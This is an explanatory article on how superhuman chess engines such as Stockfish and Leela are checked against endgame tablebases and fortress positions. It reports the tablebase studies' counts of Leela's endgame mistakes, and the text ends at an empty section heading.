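# Testing superhuman chess engines against endgame tablebases and fortress positions

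## How chess engines judge positions and why their judgments are hard to check

A chess engine is a program that chooses chess moves. Two of the best known, Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero (Leela for short), are free, rely on volunteer developers, and play far better than any human. Few people still play against them, and players use them for analysis instead. A player enters a position, and the engine returns a move and a number that shows which side is better and by how much. When a human disagrees with that number, the human is usually wrong, but sometimes the engine is, and the human can rarely tell which.

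### Search, evaluation and true value

Every engine combines evaluation, which judges a position as it stands, with search, which works through the moves that could follow. *Neural Networks for Chess* (Klein, 2022) illustrates the difference with a well-known sacrifice in which White gives up a bishop on h7 to draw out the black king. A player who only evaluates the position sees equal material and perhaps a little more space for White, but one who also searches the next few moves finds that White either checkmates or wins material. No program can search a typical position to the end of the game, so an engine stops somewhere, evaluates the positions it has reached, and uses those evaluations to score the position on the board.

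Engines usually report an evaluation in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. *PAWN* (Tang, Davulcu and colleagues, 2026) explains that +200 means White has an advantage worth roughly two extra pawns. Most chess software displays this as +2.00. Leela works internally with a predicted result between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win). According to *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Leela gives exactly −1 or +1 only when it finds a forced checkmate; all values in between are estimates.

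Chess has only three possible results, so it is not obvious what an engine's score of +0.80 estimates. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) states that best play from any position leads to a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. That result is the position's true value. It depends only on the rules, and in principle one can work it out backwards from the end of the game. A position is won for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. It is lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. Otherwise it is a draw.

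An engine can misjudge a position or make a mistake. A misjudgment is an evaluation that disagrees with the position's true value, such as +3.00 in a dead draw. A mistake is a move that worsens the true value for the player who makes it, for example by turning a win into a draw. Misjudgments often do no harm, because an engine can greatly overrate a drawn position and still play a move that keeps the draw.

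Under the fifty-move rule, a player may claim a draw once each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The stronger side can win some endgames only by going longer than that without either, so the true value of these endgames depends on whether the rule applies and how many of the fifty moves the players have already used.

### Stockfish

Stockfish examines an enormous number of positions, each very briefly. It assumes that both sides will choose their best moves, so the value of a move is the value of the position after the opponent's best reply. Alpha-beta search makes this practical by skipping replies that cannot affect the choice of move. Suppose Stockfish has found that one move keeps White at +0.50, and then finds a reply to a second move that leaves White at −1.00. The second move cannot be worth more than −1.00, whatever Black's other replies are, so Stockfish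 rejects it without examining them.

The alpha-beta shortcut returns the same answer as a full search to the same depth. Stockfish also takes shortcuts that can change the answer. It uses rules of thumb to search unpromising moves less deeply or skip them. The program works in rounds, each nominally one half-move (a move by one side) deeper than the last, and the "depth" on the screen is the number of the current round. Because of these shortcuts, depth 30 does not mean that Stockfish has checked every line of thirty half-moves.

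*Chess AI* (2021) tests Stockfish 14 on Plaskett's puzzle, a composed position with a deeply hidden idea for White. In the puzzle's original form, Stockfish put Black 2.84 pawns ahead at depth 30. In a corrected form, White has a forced checkmate 30 half-moves deep, and Stockfish reached a nominal depth of 37 before it found the right move. The paper attributes the delay to the heuristics that steer the search towards promising branches. These heuristics are also a large part of why Stockfish is so strong in other positions.

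Stockfish evaluates positions with a small neural network, a formula with a very large number of adjustable values fitted to examples during training. Because a move changes very little on the board, the network is designed so that the program can update the previous position's calculation instead of starting over. In version 19, the current release, the Stockfish developers returned to a single network after several versions with two. They trained it on hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored by a strong Leela network, so Stockfish and Leela are less independent of each other than their designs suggest.

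### Leela

Leela examines far fewer positions than Stockfish and does much more computation on each. It began as an open-source recreation of AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). AlphaZero searched 80 thousand positions a second, against 70 million for the Stockfish of that time, and did not lose a game in their 100-game match. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* reports a later comparison, in which Stockfish needed about 81,000 positions per move to play as well as Leela did with 400, or about two hundred times as many. Stockfish needed about 4.1 million with its older, hand-written evaluation.

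The Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero* describes one large network with a shared body and two outputs, often called the policy network and the value network. The policy network gives each legal move a probability, which serves as a first guess at how good the move is. The value network predicts the result of the game. In 2022, Leela's developers switched to transformers, the type of network used in large language models. Training begins with random play and no chess knowledge beyond the rules. The program plays itself, and the training software adjusts the network to fit the games.

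The network's first guesses then guide a Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of positions one at a time. Each pass is a simulation. It starts at the position on the board and follows moves down the tree until it arrives at a position that the tree does not yet contain. The program adds this position, runs the network on it once, and uses the predicted value to update the averages of all the moves that led there. At every step on the way down, the program picks the move with the highest sum

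Q + U, where U = c × P × √N / (1 + n).

Q is the average value of the simulations that have gone through the move so far, and U is a bonus for exploration. P is the probability that the policy network gave the move (its "prior"), n is the number of simulations that have tried the move, N is the number that have passed through the position, and c sets how much exploration counts. Together, Q and U steer the search towards moves that have done well and moves that have a high prior but have hardly been tried. U shrinks each time the search visits the move.

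Suppose a position has had 100 simulations and c is set to 2. Move A has a prior of 0.60, an average of 0.10 and 80 visits, which gives it a U of about 0.15 and a sum of 0.25. Move B has a prior of 0.05, an average of 0.05 and 3 visits, which gives it a U of 0.25 and a sum of 0.30. The next simulation therefore tries B, even though A has the higher prior and average. If the new position under B turns out badly, B's average falls, its U drops to 0.20, and the search goes back to A. When time runs out, the program normally plays the move with the most visits.

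This arrangement uses a few hundred simulations efficiently, but it depends heavily on the first guess. A winning move with a tiny prior may go unvisited for a long time. Even once it is visited, if its benefit only appears ten moves later, the early visits return unremarkable values that don't lead the search to try it again.

### How strong the engines are

The Elo scale rates players by strength and predicts how they will score against each other. A player rated d points above an opponent is expected to score a fraction 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the available game points, with a draw counted as half a point. This fraction is 64 per cent for a rating lead of 100 and 91 per cent for a lead of 400.

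Stockfish 19 came out on 5 September 2026. Its developers measured a gain of up to 44 rating points over Stockfish 18, which equals about 56 per cent of the points in a match between the two. They had reported a gain of up to 46 rating points for version 18 over version 17. CCRL, a volunteer group that runs engines against each other and publishes their ratings, rated Stockfish at about 3650 on its main list in November 2026. ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) lists Magnus Carlsen as the highest-rated human at 2804, with Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura 12 points behind him.

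That gap should not be taken quite literally, because engines and humans no longer play each other in rated games and nothing ties their rating scales together. If it were exact, Carlsen would be expected to score less than one point in a hundred games. Even among engines, a rating depends on which other engines are on the list. Tang and colleagues give Stockfish 18 a rating of 3692, while *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) lists the same version at 3829 in one variant with shuffled starting pieces and at 4093 in another. In the second variant, a newer engine called Reckless is rated 4101 and Leela 4080, but the margins of error are too wide to rank the three.

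Thinking time may give a better sense of the gap between engines and humans. In 2020 the Stockfish developers estimated that version 11, on an ordinary four-core processor, could hold its own against the human champion with a thousandth of his time, or about seven seconds to his two hours. They have released eight newer versions since.

### Why their errors are hard to see

Klein retells two episodes from the 1997 match that Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue. In the first game, Deep Blue made a puzzling rook move. Kasparov's team analysed it at length and concluded that the computer must have calculated a checkmate twenty or more moves ahead. According to Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's developers, the move came from a bug. In the second game, Deep Blue improved the position of its pieces instead of winning a pawn, and Kasparov hinted that a human had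 intervened. Present-day engines find that move in seconds, and Kasparov later wrote that he owed the Deep Blue team an apology. He had misjudged how the computer came to play each move, even though it was only roughly as strong as he was.

Judging an engine's moves is much harder for a human when the engine is rated several hundred points higher. A strange move from Stockfish is nearly always a good move whose point the human has missed, so it is sensible to defer to the engine. But people who defer will not catch the few strange moves that are mistakes.

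A second engine can catch some errors, but agreement between Stockfish and Leela is weaker evidence than it seems when one has learned from positions that the other scored, because it may have learned the other's misjudgments too. Running the same engine for longer helped in Plaskett's puzzle, but only because the solution was already known. Someone who didn't know the solution and stopped at depth 30 would have had no sign that seven more rounds of search would overturn the verdict.

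Match results do not show how close an engine is to perfect play either, because they only rank engines against each other. The 44-point gap between Stockfish 18 and Stockfish 19 could arise whether both engines were close to perfect play or far from it.

Martin Müller, a computer scientist who presented the work of Haque, Husna and colleagues in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, nevertheless argues that the engines must still be making mistakes. The opening position has a single true value, which means that if both sides played perfectly, either the same colour would win every game or every game would be a draw. But when AlphaZero-style programs play against themselves, White wins some games and Black wins others, so some of those games must contain mistakes.

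The argument needs a fixed starting position, which matters when reading tournament scores. In the 2026 final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, the leading engine tournament, Stockfish beat Reckless with 41 wins, 36 draws and 23 losses (Chessdom, *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the superfinal*). The losses do not prove that Stockfish made any mistakes, because the organisers impose the openings and may have given it lost positions. Many of the openings are lopsided because balanced ones no longer separate the top engines. To keep this fair, the two engines play each opening twice with colours reversed.

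Such pairs of games allow a sharper version of Müller's argument. A perfect player would score at least the opening's true value from each side, and therefore at least one point out of two, so it could never lose a pair. Stockfish 19 wins more than three times as many pairs against Stockfish 18 as it loses, but it has made at least one mistake in each of the pairs it loses.

Neither version of the argument shows where the mistakes are. A lost pair of games may run to a couple of hundred moves, and only engines like the one that played the wrong move are strong enough to identify it. A long run of draws doesn't show that the engines are free of errors either, because two engines with the same misjudgment may never exploit it against each other. The results also don't show whether the errors are isolated or come from a blind spot, meaning a describable class of positions in which an engine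 errs systematically. Related programs do have blind spots. Müller cites KataGo, a Go engine of the AlphaZero type, which opponents have beaten by exploiting its failure to recognize one kind of encirclement.

Checking an engine's judgment requires an answer from outside the engines. Müller says no human or computer knows what perfect play is in openings and middlegames, but outside answers are available for some positions of two kinds. The first kind is endgames covered by a tablebase, a computed table that gives the true value of every position with a given small set of pieces, currently up to seven including the kings. The second is fortresses, in which the side with less material holds a draw because the opponent has no way in. A human can often show this with a short argument.

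## What a tablebase proves and how much of chess it covers

A program that uses an endgame tablebase looks up a position's true value instead of searching or evaluating. Programs build the tables by retrograde analysis, starting from positions where the game is over and working backwards. The mathematician Richard Bellman proposed the method for chess and checkers in 1965, and Hurd and Haworth's *Data Assurance in Opaque Computations* traces the first computed tables to Thomas Ströhlein's 1970 doctoral thesis.

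### Working backwards from checkmate

King and rook against king is a convenient example because only the side with the rook (here White) can win. The program first lists every legal position. Without pawns, rotating or reflecting the board does not affect play, so many positions are duplicates. Removing them leaves 462 legal arrangements of the two kings, according to Chess Programming Wiki's *Thompson's Databases*. The rook can stand on any of the other 62 squares, which gives 28,644 arrangements with White to move and as many with Black to move. Some of the arrangements with White to move are illegal because the black king would already be in check.

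The program marks all the checkmates. It then takes back one half-move at a time from the positions it has just marked and applies the rule for true values to each position it reaches. A position with White to move is a win for White if at least one move leads to a marked position, while a position with Black to move is a win for White only if every legal move does.

The table follows this through five positions. A square's name gives its file (a to h, from White's left) and its rank (1 to 8, from White's side).

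| White | Black | To move | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King b6, rook h8 | King b8 | Black | Checkmate | The rook gives check and the king has no safe square |
| King b6, rook h1 | King b8 | White | Win in 1 half-move | Rook to h8 is checkmate |
| King b6, rook h1 | King a8 | Black | Loss in 2 | The only legal move is king to b8 |
| King c6, rook h1 | King a8 | White | Win in 3 | King to b6 leaves Black with only king to b8 |
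| King b6, rook h1 | King b8 | Black | Loss in 4 | King to a8 allows mate at once, and king to c8 only delays it |

The program reaches the position in the bottom row in its second round, because king to a8 allows immediate mate. It cannot mark the position yet, because Black can also play king to c8, after which White has no mate in one. A round later it finds that White also wins after king to c8, by moving the rook to d1, which forces the black king back to b8, and then mating on d8. Every black move is now known to lose, so the program records the length of Black's longest defence.

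The program stops when a round marks nothing new, and every position still unmarked is a draw. With king and rook against king, the longest win takes sixteen moves. In some of the draws, Black can take an undefended rook, as when the black king is on a8, the rook on b7 and the white king on h1. Others are stalemates, where the player to move is not in check but has no legal move, as when the white king is on b6 instead. The program has to handle stalemate separately, because "every legal move loses" is trivially true of a player with no legal moves.

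Taking the rook leaves two bare kings, which is a different endgame. To build a larger table, a program likewise needs finished tables for every endgame that a capture or promotion could lead to. If both sides have enough material to win, it also has to repeat the marking for Black's wins.

### Why this is a proof, and what can still go wrong

For a marked position, the table contains the winning moves against every defence. Proving a draw takes a further argument. If White is to move in an unmarked position, no move leads to a white win, because otherwise the program would have marked the position. If Black is to move, it is stalemate or at least one move leads to another unmarked position. Black can therefore stay for ever in unmarked positions, none of which is a checkmate of Black. The same argument with the colours reversed shows that Black can't force a win either.

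A tablebase's results follow from the rules of chess, without anyone judging how good a position looks, provided that the program applies the rules correctly. *Formally verified tablebase generator in Coq* presents a generator from 2023 with a machine-checked proof that it lists a position as mate in n exactly when it is one, and leaves it out exactly when it is a draw. The author tried the generator on a simple game in which three hunters trap a bear, and doubts that it could handle chess endgames with more than four pieces. Hurd and Haworth describe chess tables with a comparable proof, but only for four pieces without pawns. Their numbers agreed with those in Eugene Nalimov's widely used tables.

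Larger tables rely on ordinary testing, and Hurd and Haworth collected cases in which it missed errors. One generator overlooked positions that were already checkmate in endgames where no win takes longer than one move. The error corrupted seven four-piece tables and spread from them to 35 five-piece tables and many six-piece ones before Marc Bourzutschky, who computes endgame tables, noticed it. Another table, for queen and pawn against queen, was correct only if every promotion was to a queen.

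Tables can contain errors, and even correct ones can be corrupted or misread. The team that computed tables for checkers found faults in processors, memory and disks, and comparing their results with an independent set revealed errors in both. In a checkers world championship, the program KingsRow lost a drawn position because its code misread a table file. Users can detect damaged files by comparing checksums, but this won't reveal errors caused by a bug in the program that wrote the file.

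A second computation by a different program is better evidence. Nalimov ran a separate check on each of his tables, but the checking program shared 80 per cent of its code with the generator. The record seven-piece win has stronger support. Rocky64, in *Eight-piece tablebases*, reports that Bourzutschky and Yakov Konoval found a win that takes 517 moves to force a capture, and the later Syzygy tables, generated by a different program, contain a win of the same length. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) takes the same precaution on a small scale, using a generator the researchers wrote themselves for two chess endgames so that the answer key shared no code or data with the neural network they were testing.

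By convention, existing tables assume that neither player can castle. This hardly affects real games. According to Hurd and Haworth, no game had reached move 49 with a player still entitled to castle. But composers of chess studies do use castling in positions with few pieces, and a table can give the wrong answer for those positions.

### Distances and the fifty-move rule

A table that gave only wins, draws and losses would not be enough to play from. A program could move from one won position to another without ever getting closer to mate. Most tables therefore also store a distance, on the assumption that the winner hurries and the loser delays. Lichess' *Op1*, an announcement by the free chess site Lichess, defines the three common ones:

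- Depth to mate (DTM) is the number of moves to checkmate.
- Depth to conversion (DTC) is the number of moves to checkmate, or to a capture or promotion that keeps the win.
- Depth to zeroing (DTZ) is the number of moves to checkmate, or to a capture or any pawn move that keeps the win. Captures and pawn moves set the count for the fifty-move rule back to zero.

In the 517-move position, White has a queen and a knight against a rook, a bishop and a knight. Its DTC is 517 moves and its DTM is 545. Playing by DTZ can look strange, because it favours pushing a pawn as early as possible even when a human would improve the pieces first. But DTZ is the only one of the three distances that reliably avoids a fifty-move draw when one can be avoided. Programs must identify which distance they are reading. Hurd and Haworth give an example in which an engine treats DTZ as DTM and does not take a rook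 it could capture without loss, because the capture starts a new and longer count.

Under the fifty-move rule the 517-move win is a draw, since the defender can claim one long before the capture. The Syzygy tables, which Ronald de Man released in 2013, account for the rule with five results instead of three. *Endgame tablebases* (Silver, 2018) lists them: an unconditional win, a win that the opponent can spoil by claiming a draw, a draw, a loss that the player can save by claiming a draw, and an unconditional loss. Players call the spoiled wins "cursed wins" and the saved losses "blessed losses".

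These results assume that the fifty-move count starts at zero. Suppose White has a win with a DTZ of 30 moves, but the players have already made 25 moves each without a capture or pawn move. White would need to reach move 55 of the count, so Black can claim a draw first.

The fifty-move rule has also changed. Thompson's tables showed that two bishops usually beat a knight, contrary to an old belief that the knight's side could hold a fortress. But EG, a magazine for endgame studies, reported that the win could take 66 moves without a capture. The world chess federation extended the limit for this and several other endgames, then returned to fifty moves for all of them in 1992. In correspondence chess, players may claim a tablebase win even if it takes longer than the fifty-move rule allows, so cursed wins count as wins.

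An engine that evaluates a cursed win as 0.00 is therefore right under normal tournament rules and wrong under correspondence rules, so anyone testing an engine has to choose the rules first. The choice does not always matter much. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, which uses tablebases to study human games, ignores the fifty-move rule because its effect there was negligible.

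### Walter Browne against a perfect defence

Ken Thompson, the computer scientist known for Unix, was among the first to use a tablebase against strong players. He had computed queen against rook, an endgame that the side with the queen normally wins. *How God plays chess*, a ChessBase article, describes how its author challenged top players at a tournament to win this endgame against the computer. They called it "quite easy" but failed repeatedly.

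The best-known player to struggle against the table was the grandmaster Walter Browne, then United States champion. Silver dates his match to 1977, while *Browne v Belle* and *MARK RUBERY CHESS* give 1978. Browne played the side with the queen, and Thompson's chess machine Belle defended with the rook, using the table to find the move that held out longest. With perfect play, Browne could have won the rook or given mate within 31 moves. After 45 moves, he saw that he would not manage it within fifty and conceded a draw. He studied the endgame, tried again from another position, and captured the rook on the fiftieth move.

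Experts were right that the queen wins, but they underestimated how hard the win is. Rubery suggests this is because the defender in practice usually doesn't know how to make it difficult. The endgame's reputation rested on games between humans, so it reflected defenders' mistakes as well as the position.

Browne could learn the technique, but some tablebase wins seem much harder for people to understand. In 1991 Lewis Stiller used a computer with 65,536 processors to solve the endgame of rook and bishop against two knights, and found wins in which the first capture came after 223 moves. Silver reports that Frederic Friedel, of the chess publisher ChessBase, showed two positions from this endgame to Garry Kasparov's training team. To get from one position to the other, White had to find 28 moves in a row, each the only one that kept the win. Friedel asked which position came first. The team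 could not tell, and Kasparov said the two looked completely equivalent.

### Seven pieces and part of eight

The full seven-piece Syzygy set dates from August 2018. According to revoof's *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, Bojun Guo generated it with de Man's program on two machines, one with more than a terabyte of memory. It covers 423,836,835,667,331 positions and takes up 18.4 terabytes, or about a third of a bit per position. Every legal position with up to seven pieces, counting kings and pawns, now has a known value unless a player can still castle.

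In February 2026, Lichess announced public tables for a large group of eight-piece positions. Bourzutschky computed them, and Niklas Fiekas helped bring them online. The tables store DTC and take up 63 tebibytes (about 69 terabytes).

The group is called "op1", for one opposing pair. Each position must contain at least one white pawn and one black pawn on the same file, each in the other's path. A white pawn on a2 and a black pawn on a7 qualify despite the distance between them, but a white pawn on a3 and a black pawn on a2 do not, because they have already passed each other. The tables leave out very lopsided positions in which one side has only a king and a pawn.

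Neither pawn of an opposing pair can promote until there is a capture. Until then, the position stays in op1 whatever the other pieces and pawns do, and any capture leads to a seven-piece position with a known value. Bourzutschky could therefore solve the group without solving the rest of the eight-piece endgames. Restricting the group to opposing pairs also saves space, because they make up only 120 of the 2,256 ways to place one white and one black pawn on the board.

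Op1 has about 5.0 × 10^14 positions, which is only 1.3 per cent of all legal positions with eight pieces. Yet Lichess found that about half of the eight-piece endgames in both human and engine games belong to it. A game begins with eight opposing pairs of pawns, and one of them often survives. One such endgame arose in the ninth game of the world championship match that Anatoly Karpov and Kasparov began in 1984. Analysts took about thirty years to establish that a single bishop move, to h1, would have drawn, and the new tables confirm this at once.

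A complete eight-piece set would cover about 3.8 × 10^16 positions, nearly a hundred times as many as the seven-piece set. A program must solve endgames without pawns first, then those with one pawn, and so on up to six, because each promotion leads to a table with one fewer pawn. To solve rook and three pawns against rook and pawn, it needs 175 other eight-piece tables, though it would need only eight if pawns could promote only to queens.

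In the forum discussion *Tablebase suggestion* (2026), jkominek, syzygy and Geezer one considered tables that allow promotion only to a queen. Geezer one guessed that these tables would be wrong for less than one per cent of positions and would still make engines stronger. De Man, who posts as syzygy, objected that one wrong position spoils a whole section of a table. His objection seems decisive for checking engines, because if an engine and such a table disagreed, nobody could be sure which was wrong.

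In *Tablebase suggestion* (Nordlandia and syzygy, 2026), de Man estimated that the largest tables without pawns would need 37.2 terabytes of working memory at one byte per position, but that a more economical algorithm should run on a machine with four terabytes. The finished set would take one to two petabytes, which "fits in a room". He expects that someone will eventually compute it, although Lichess says that a full set is not on the horizon. Some nine-piece positions are already within reach because the same trick works with two opposing pairs, where any capture leads to an op1 position.

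Even a full eight-piece set would hardly change the proportion of chess positions covered. Hurd (2011), in *Formally Verified Endgame Tables*, cites Claude Shannon's estimate of about 10^43 possible chess positions. The seven-piece set and op1 together contain about 10^15 positions, or roughly one in 10^28, and none has more than eight of the 32 pieces that start the game.

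## What counts as a mistake and how many the tablebases find

To check an engine's move against a tablebase, a tester looks up the positions before and after the move. If the true value has become worse for the player who moved, the move was a mistake. Researchers at the University of Alberta have checked tens of millions of moves this way. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) tested Leela on endgames with three and four pieces. Haque's 2021 master's thesis of the same title also included a five-piece endgame. *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) compared the two engines, but its design makes the Stockfish figures hard to use.

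### Three ways to fail

An engine can make a mistake, or it can misjudge a position and still play a correct move. It can also win more slowly than necessary. For example, if White can force mate in ten moves, an engine playing White may choose a move that keeps the win but leaves mate twenty moves away.

The Alberta studies count only mistakes. A move that keeps the win is correct even if it is slow. The engine's evaluation of the position doesn't matter, so the counts would not include the misjudgments typical of fortresses. Lost positions are excluded because no move can make them worse. The count also treats all drawing moves alike, but *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* points out that one drawing move may set the opponent a much harder task than another.

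If an engine kept a winning position but never made progress, the game would be drawn under the fifty-move rule. A test that grades each move separately and ignores slow wins would still give that engine a perfect score. Haque left it to future work to measure how often Leela would do this.

To catch slow play, a tester has to play the endgame out. Haque describes an older study in which a program built by genetic programming won all 17 test positions with king and rook against king, but took 11 moves on average when 9 would have been enough. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* reports that two neural networks that follow hand-written rules of thumb did worse. Against an opponent that searches ahead, they succeeded in about 62 per cent of cases with a rook and 54 per cent with a queen. Two other networks, which read the distance to mate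 from a precomputed table, forced mate from every position and never exceeded the theoretical maximum of 16 moves with a rook and 10 with a queen.

### Leela in nine endgames

Haque and colleagues used Leela 0.27 with two networks from the same training run. The weak network came from early in the run, after only 60 updates from random play. The strong network was the run's best as of May 2021. Their ratings, 1717 and 3062, come from Leela's games against itself.

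The researchers tested each network with and without search. Without search, Leela plays the move its policy network gives the highest probability. With search, it ran 400, 800 or 1,600 simulations per move. (Leela uses 800 when it plays itself for training.) These are few simulations, but the tests were slow, and a single endgame, queen against queen, took 30 days to run.

Symmetrical positions count only once, and a position qualifies only if its legal moves lead to at least two different results, since otherwise no mistake is possible. The test covers the nine endgames below. According to Haque's thesis, the four-piece set leaves out endgames in which a bare king faces three pieces and those, such as rook against bishop, in which only one side can win. The paper's description of the test as covering all non-trivial endgames with three and four pieces is therefore too broad. The table gives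 the number of mistakes. The counts for 1,600 simulations come from the thesis.

| Endgame (kings omitted) | Positions | Weak, no search | Weak, 400 simulations | Strong, no search | Strong, 400 | Strong, 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn v nothing | 8,596 | 390 | 13 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Queen v nothing | 20,743 | 109 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rook v nothing | 24,692 | 69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Queen v queen | 2,055,004 | 175,623 | 12,740 | 3,075 | 36 | 6 |
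| Queen v rook | 1,579,833 | 141,104 | 3,750 | 4,011 | 46 | 1 |
| Rook v rook | 2,429,734 | 177,263 | 6,097 | 252 | 0 | 0 |
| Pawn v pawn | 4,733,080 | 474,896 | 41,763 | 20,884 | 423 | 52 |
| Pawn v queen | 4,320,585 | 449,807 | 46,981 | 6,132 | 13 | 4 |
| Pawn v rook | 5,514,997 | 643,187 | 60,605 | 13,227 | 196 | 26 |

Across all six four-piece endgames, the weak network on its own makes a mistake in about 10 per cent of positions, and the strong network in 0.23 per cent. The strong network makes one mistake in about 29,000 positions with 400 simulations, and one in about 232,000 with 1,600 simulations.

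A better network and more search can partly substitute for each other. In total, the weak network makes about 80,000 mistakes with 1,600 simulations, more than the strong network makes without search. In queen against rook, however, the weak network needs only 400 simulations to do slightly better than the strong network without search.

Haque and colleagues conclude that networks approach perfect play as they train for longer. That may well be true, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. According to the thesis, the strong network is also larger, with 30 blocks of layers instead of 24, and has two outputs that the weak one lacks.

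In practice, engines can avoid all of these mistakes by using tablebases themselves. According to the Stockfish (2021) documentation for version 14, an engine with tables loaded discards every move that would throw away a win or a draw, then searches only the rest. The tests are interesting because they show how an engine plays without tablebases, as it must in positions with more pieces than the tables cover.

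### Decision depth and rare positions

Haque and colleagues sorted positions by decision depth to find out which ones lead to mistakes. In a won position, this is the number of half-moves to mate. In a drawn position, it is the longest distance to mate after any of the losing moves. If three moves lose, allowing mate in 15, 15 and 17 half-moves, the decision depth is 17, because the most deceptive of the three takes that long to punish.

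Without search, mistakes don't closely follow decision depth, although one would expect them to increase with it. The strong network errs most often at depths that few positions in the endgame share, even when those depths are shallow. With 400 simulations, the remaining mistakes in queen against rook are all at high decision depths, and how common a depth is no longer matters. Among those high depths, the error rate rises and falls without any simple trend.

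Search still leaves mistakes below a depth of 35 in some endgames, although Müller says in his talk on the work of Haque and colleagues that it removes them all. In pawn against pawn, the researchers found a position with a decision depth of 33 where the engine still makes a mistake with 1,600 simulations. In queen against queen, they found one with a depth of 23 where it makes a mistake with 400.

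The link with rarity may arise because the network has seen few such positions in training, but this is still only a plausible guess. The researchers measured how common each depth is in the tablebase, not in Leela's training games, and the two may differ a lot. The thesis lists a count of the training games as future work.

The draws in queen against rook fit the same guess. Draws make up about 3.5 per cent of this endgame, since the queen nearly always wins and most of the other positions are wins for the rook's side. Without search, the strong network makes mistakes in 2 per cent of drawn positions and 0.15 per cent of won ones. With 400 simulations, the rates fall to 0.029 and 0.0014 per cent. These lower rates imply that about 25 of the 46 mistakes were in draws, although draws were only about one in eighteen of the positions tested.

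In queen against queen, where draws are common, the network without search makes mistakes in 0.03 per cent of drawn positions and 0.30 per cent of won ones. In pawn against pawn, the two rates are almost the same. The paper also gives separate rates for pawn against queen and pawn against rook, but these contradict its totals. The pawn against rook rates would imply thousands of mistakes with 400 simulations, but the total is 196.

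### When search doesn't help

Search usually corrects the policy network quickly. In one of the researchers' examples, a queen check on g1 wins and a move to a1 only draws. The policy network gives the move to a1 a slightly higher probability, 0.107 against 0.097 for the check. But the value network gives 0.35 after the check and 0.01 after the move to a1, so the search switches to the check after a few simulations.

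In the next example both networks are wrong. White has a king on c4 and a pawn on c7. Black has a king on a5 and a rook on b4, which is giving check. White wins by moving the king to d3 or d5, but Leela moves it to c3. Black can then move the rook to b6. If White promotes to a queen, the rook gives check on c6, and capturing the rook is stalemate.

| Move | True value | Policy network's probability | Value network's prediction |
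|---|---|---|---|
| King to c3 | Draw | 0.32 | 0.91 |
| King to d3 | Win | 0.28 | 0.85 |
| King to d5 | Win | 0.28 | 0.39 |

The value network misjudges the position after king to c3, rating it as nearly won when it is a draw, and here the misjudgment causes a mistake. The simulations are spread over all three moves, but king to c3 has the highest average for about the first 6,000. The average for king to d3 slowly climbs, and the engine plays it after about 12,000 simulations. The decision depth is 59 half-moves, most of which White spends winning with queen against rook.

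A more surprising mistake occurs when the policy network ranks the right move first but the search selects a different one. In one such position, White has a king on a3 and a pawn on d2, and Black has a king on b1 and a pawn on g7. Moving the white pawn to d4 wins, while moving the king to b3 draws. The policy network ranks the pawn move slightly higher, at 0.356 to 0.348. The value network gives the king move the higher value, 0.146 to 0.105, and the search also selects the king move with up to 1,600 simulations.

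In the winning line, both players promote a pawn on their fifth move. White then gives three checks with the new queen, the last of them from a1. The black king is on d1, between the two queens, and when it steps aside White takes the black queen. Until that last check, the value network rates the position as little better than a draw. After it, the predictions jump above 0.99. The search tree must therefore reach White's eighth move to find the win, which takes about 2,200 simulations. From 2,700 simulations on, the engine plays the pawn move.

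Haque explains why the engine can still choose a wrong move when its policy network is correct. In the formula Q + U, the policy network's probability affects only U, which shrinks with each visit, so a longer search depends more on Q, the average of the value network's predictions. If those predictions are wrong for most of the positions that follow the winning move, extra simulations lead the search away from that move until the tree reaches positions where the predictions are right.

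The thesis contains a more extreme case with five pieces. White has a king on d5, a rook on e7 and a queen on g1 against a king on a8 and a queen on f5. The policy network picks a winning rook move, and the search keeps it for the first 36 simulations. The search then switches to a king move that only draws, later to another, and doesn't settle on a winning move until 80,187 simulations. At AlphaZero's speed in its match against Stockfish, that would take about a second, so a tournament engine might well get this position right. Still, a test at 36, 400 and 1,600 simulations would suggest that search makes the engine worse in this position.

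### Five pieces

Haque's five-piece endgame is queen and rook against queen. It has about 122 million legal positions, and the thesis uses a random sample of one per cent. Removing positions in which no mistake is possible left 683,022 wins and 147,694 draws. The table gives the strong network's mistakes as a percentage of each group.

| Simulations | Won positions | Drawn positions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
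| None | 1.137 | 5.186 | 1.857 |
| 400 | 0.040 | 0.297 | 0.086 |
| 800 | 0.025 | 0.170 | 0.052 |
| 1,600 | 0.011 | 0.105 | 0.028 |

Here draws are harder than wins, unlike in most of the four-piece endgames. More search helps again, but even with 1,600 simulations Leela makes about one mistake per 3,600 positions, roughly 65 times the rate in the four-piece endgames.

Haque concludes that performance gets worse as the number of pieces grows. One endgame is weak evidence for this, especially as Haque chose it for the thesis because its long wins make it difficult. The figures from Sadmine and colleagues are less clear. Without search, their version of Leela did about as well in won positions with queen and bishop against pawn as in those with rook against pawn, despite the extra piece.

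Nor is the longest win necessarily the hardest to start. The deepest position in queen and rook against queen is 131 half-moves from mate. White is in check and has four king moves, of which two win, one draws and one loses. The policy network and the search both choose a winning move from the outset. Decision depth measures how long it takes to prove that a move is right, and sometimes the right move looks best anyway. (Choosing the first move correctly doesn't show that Leela could play the other 65, of course.)

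### Stockfish against Leela

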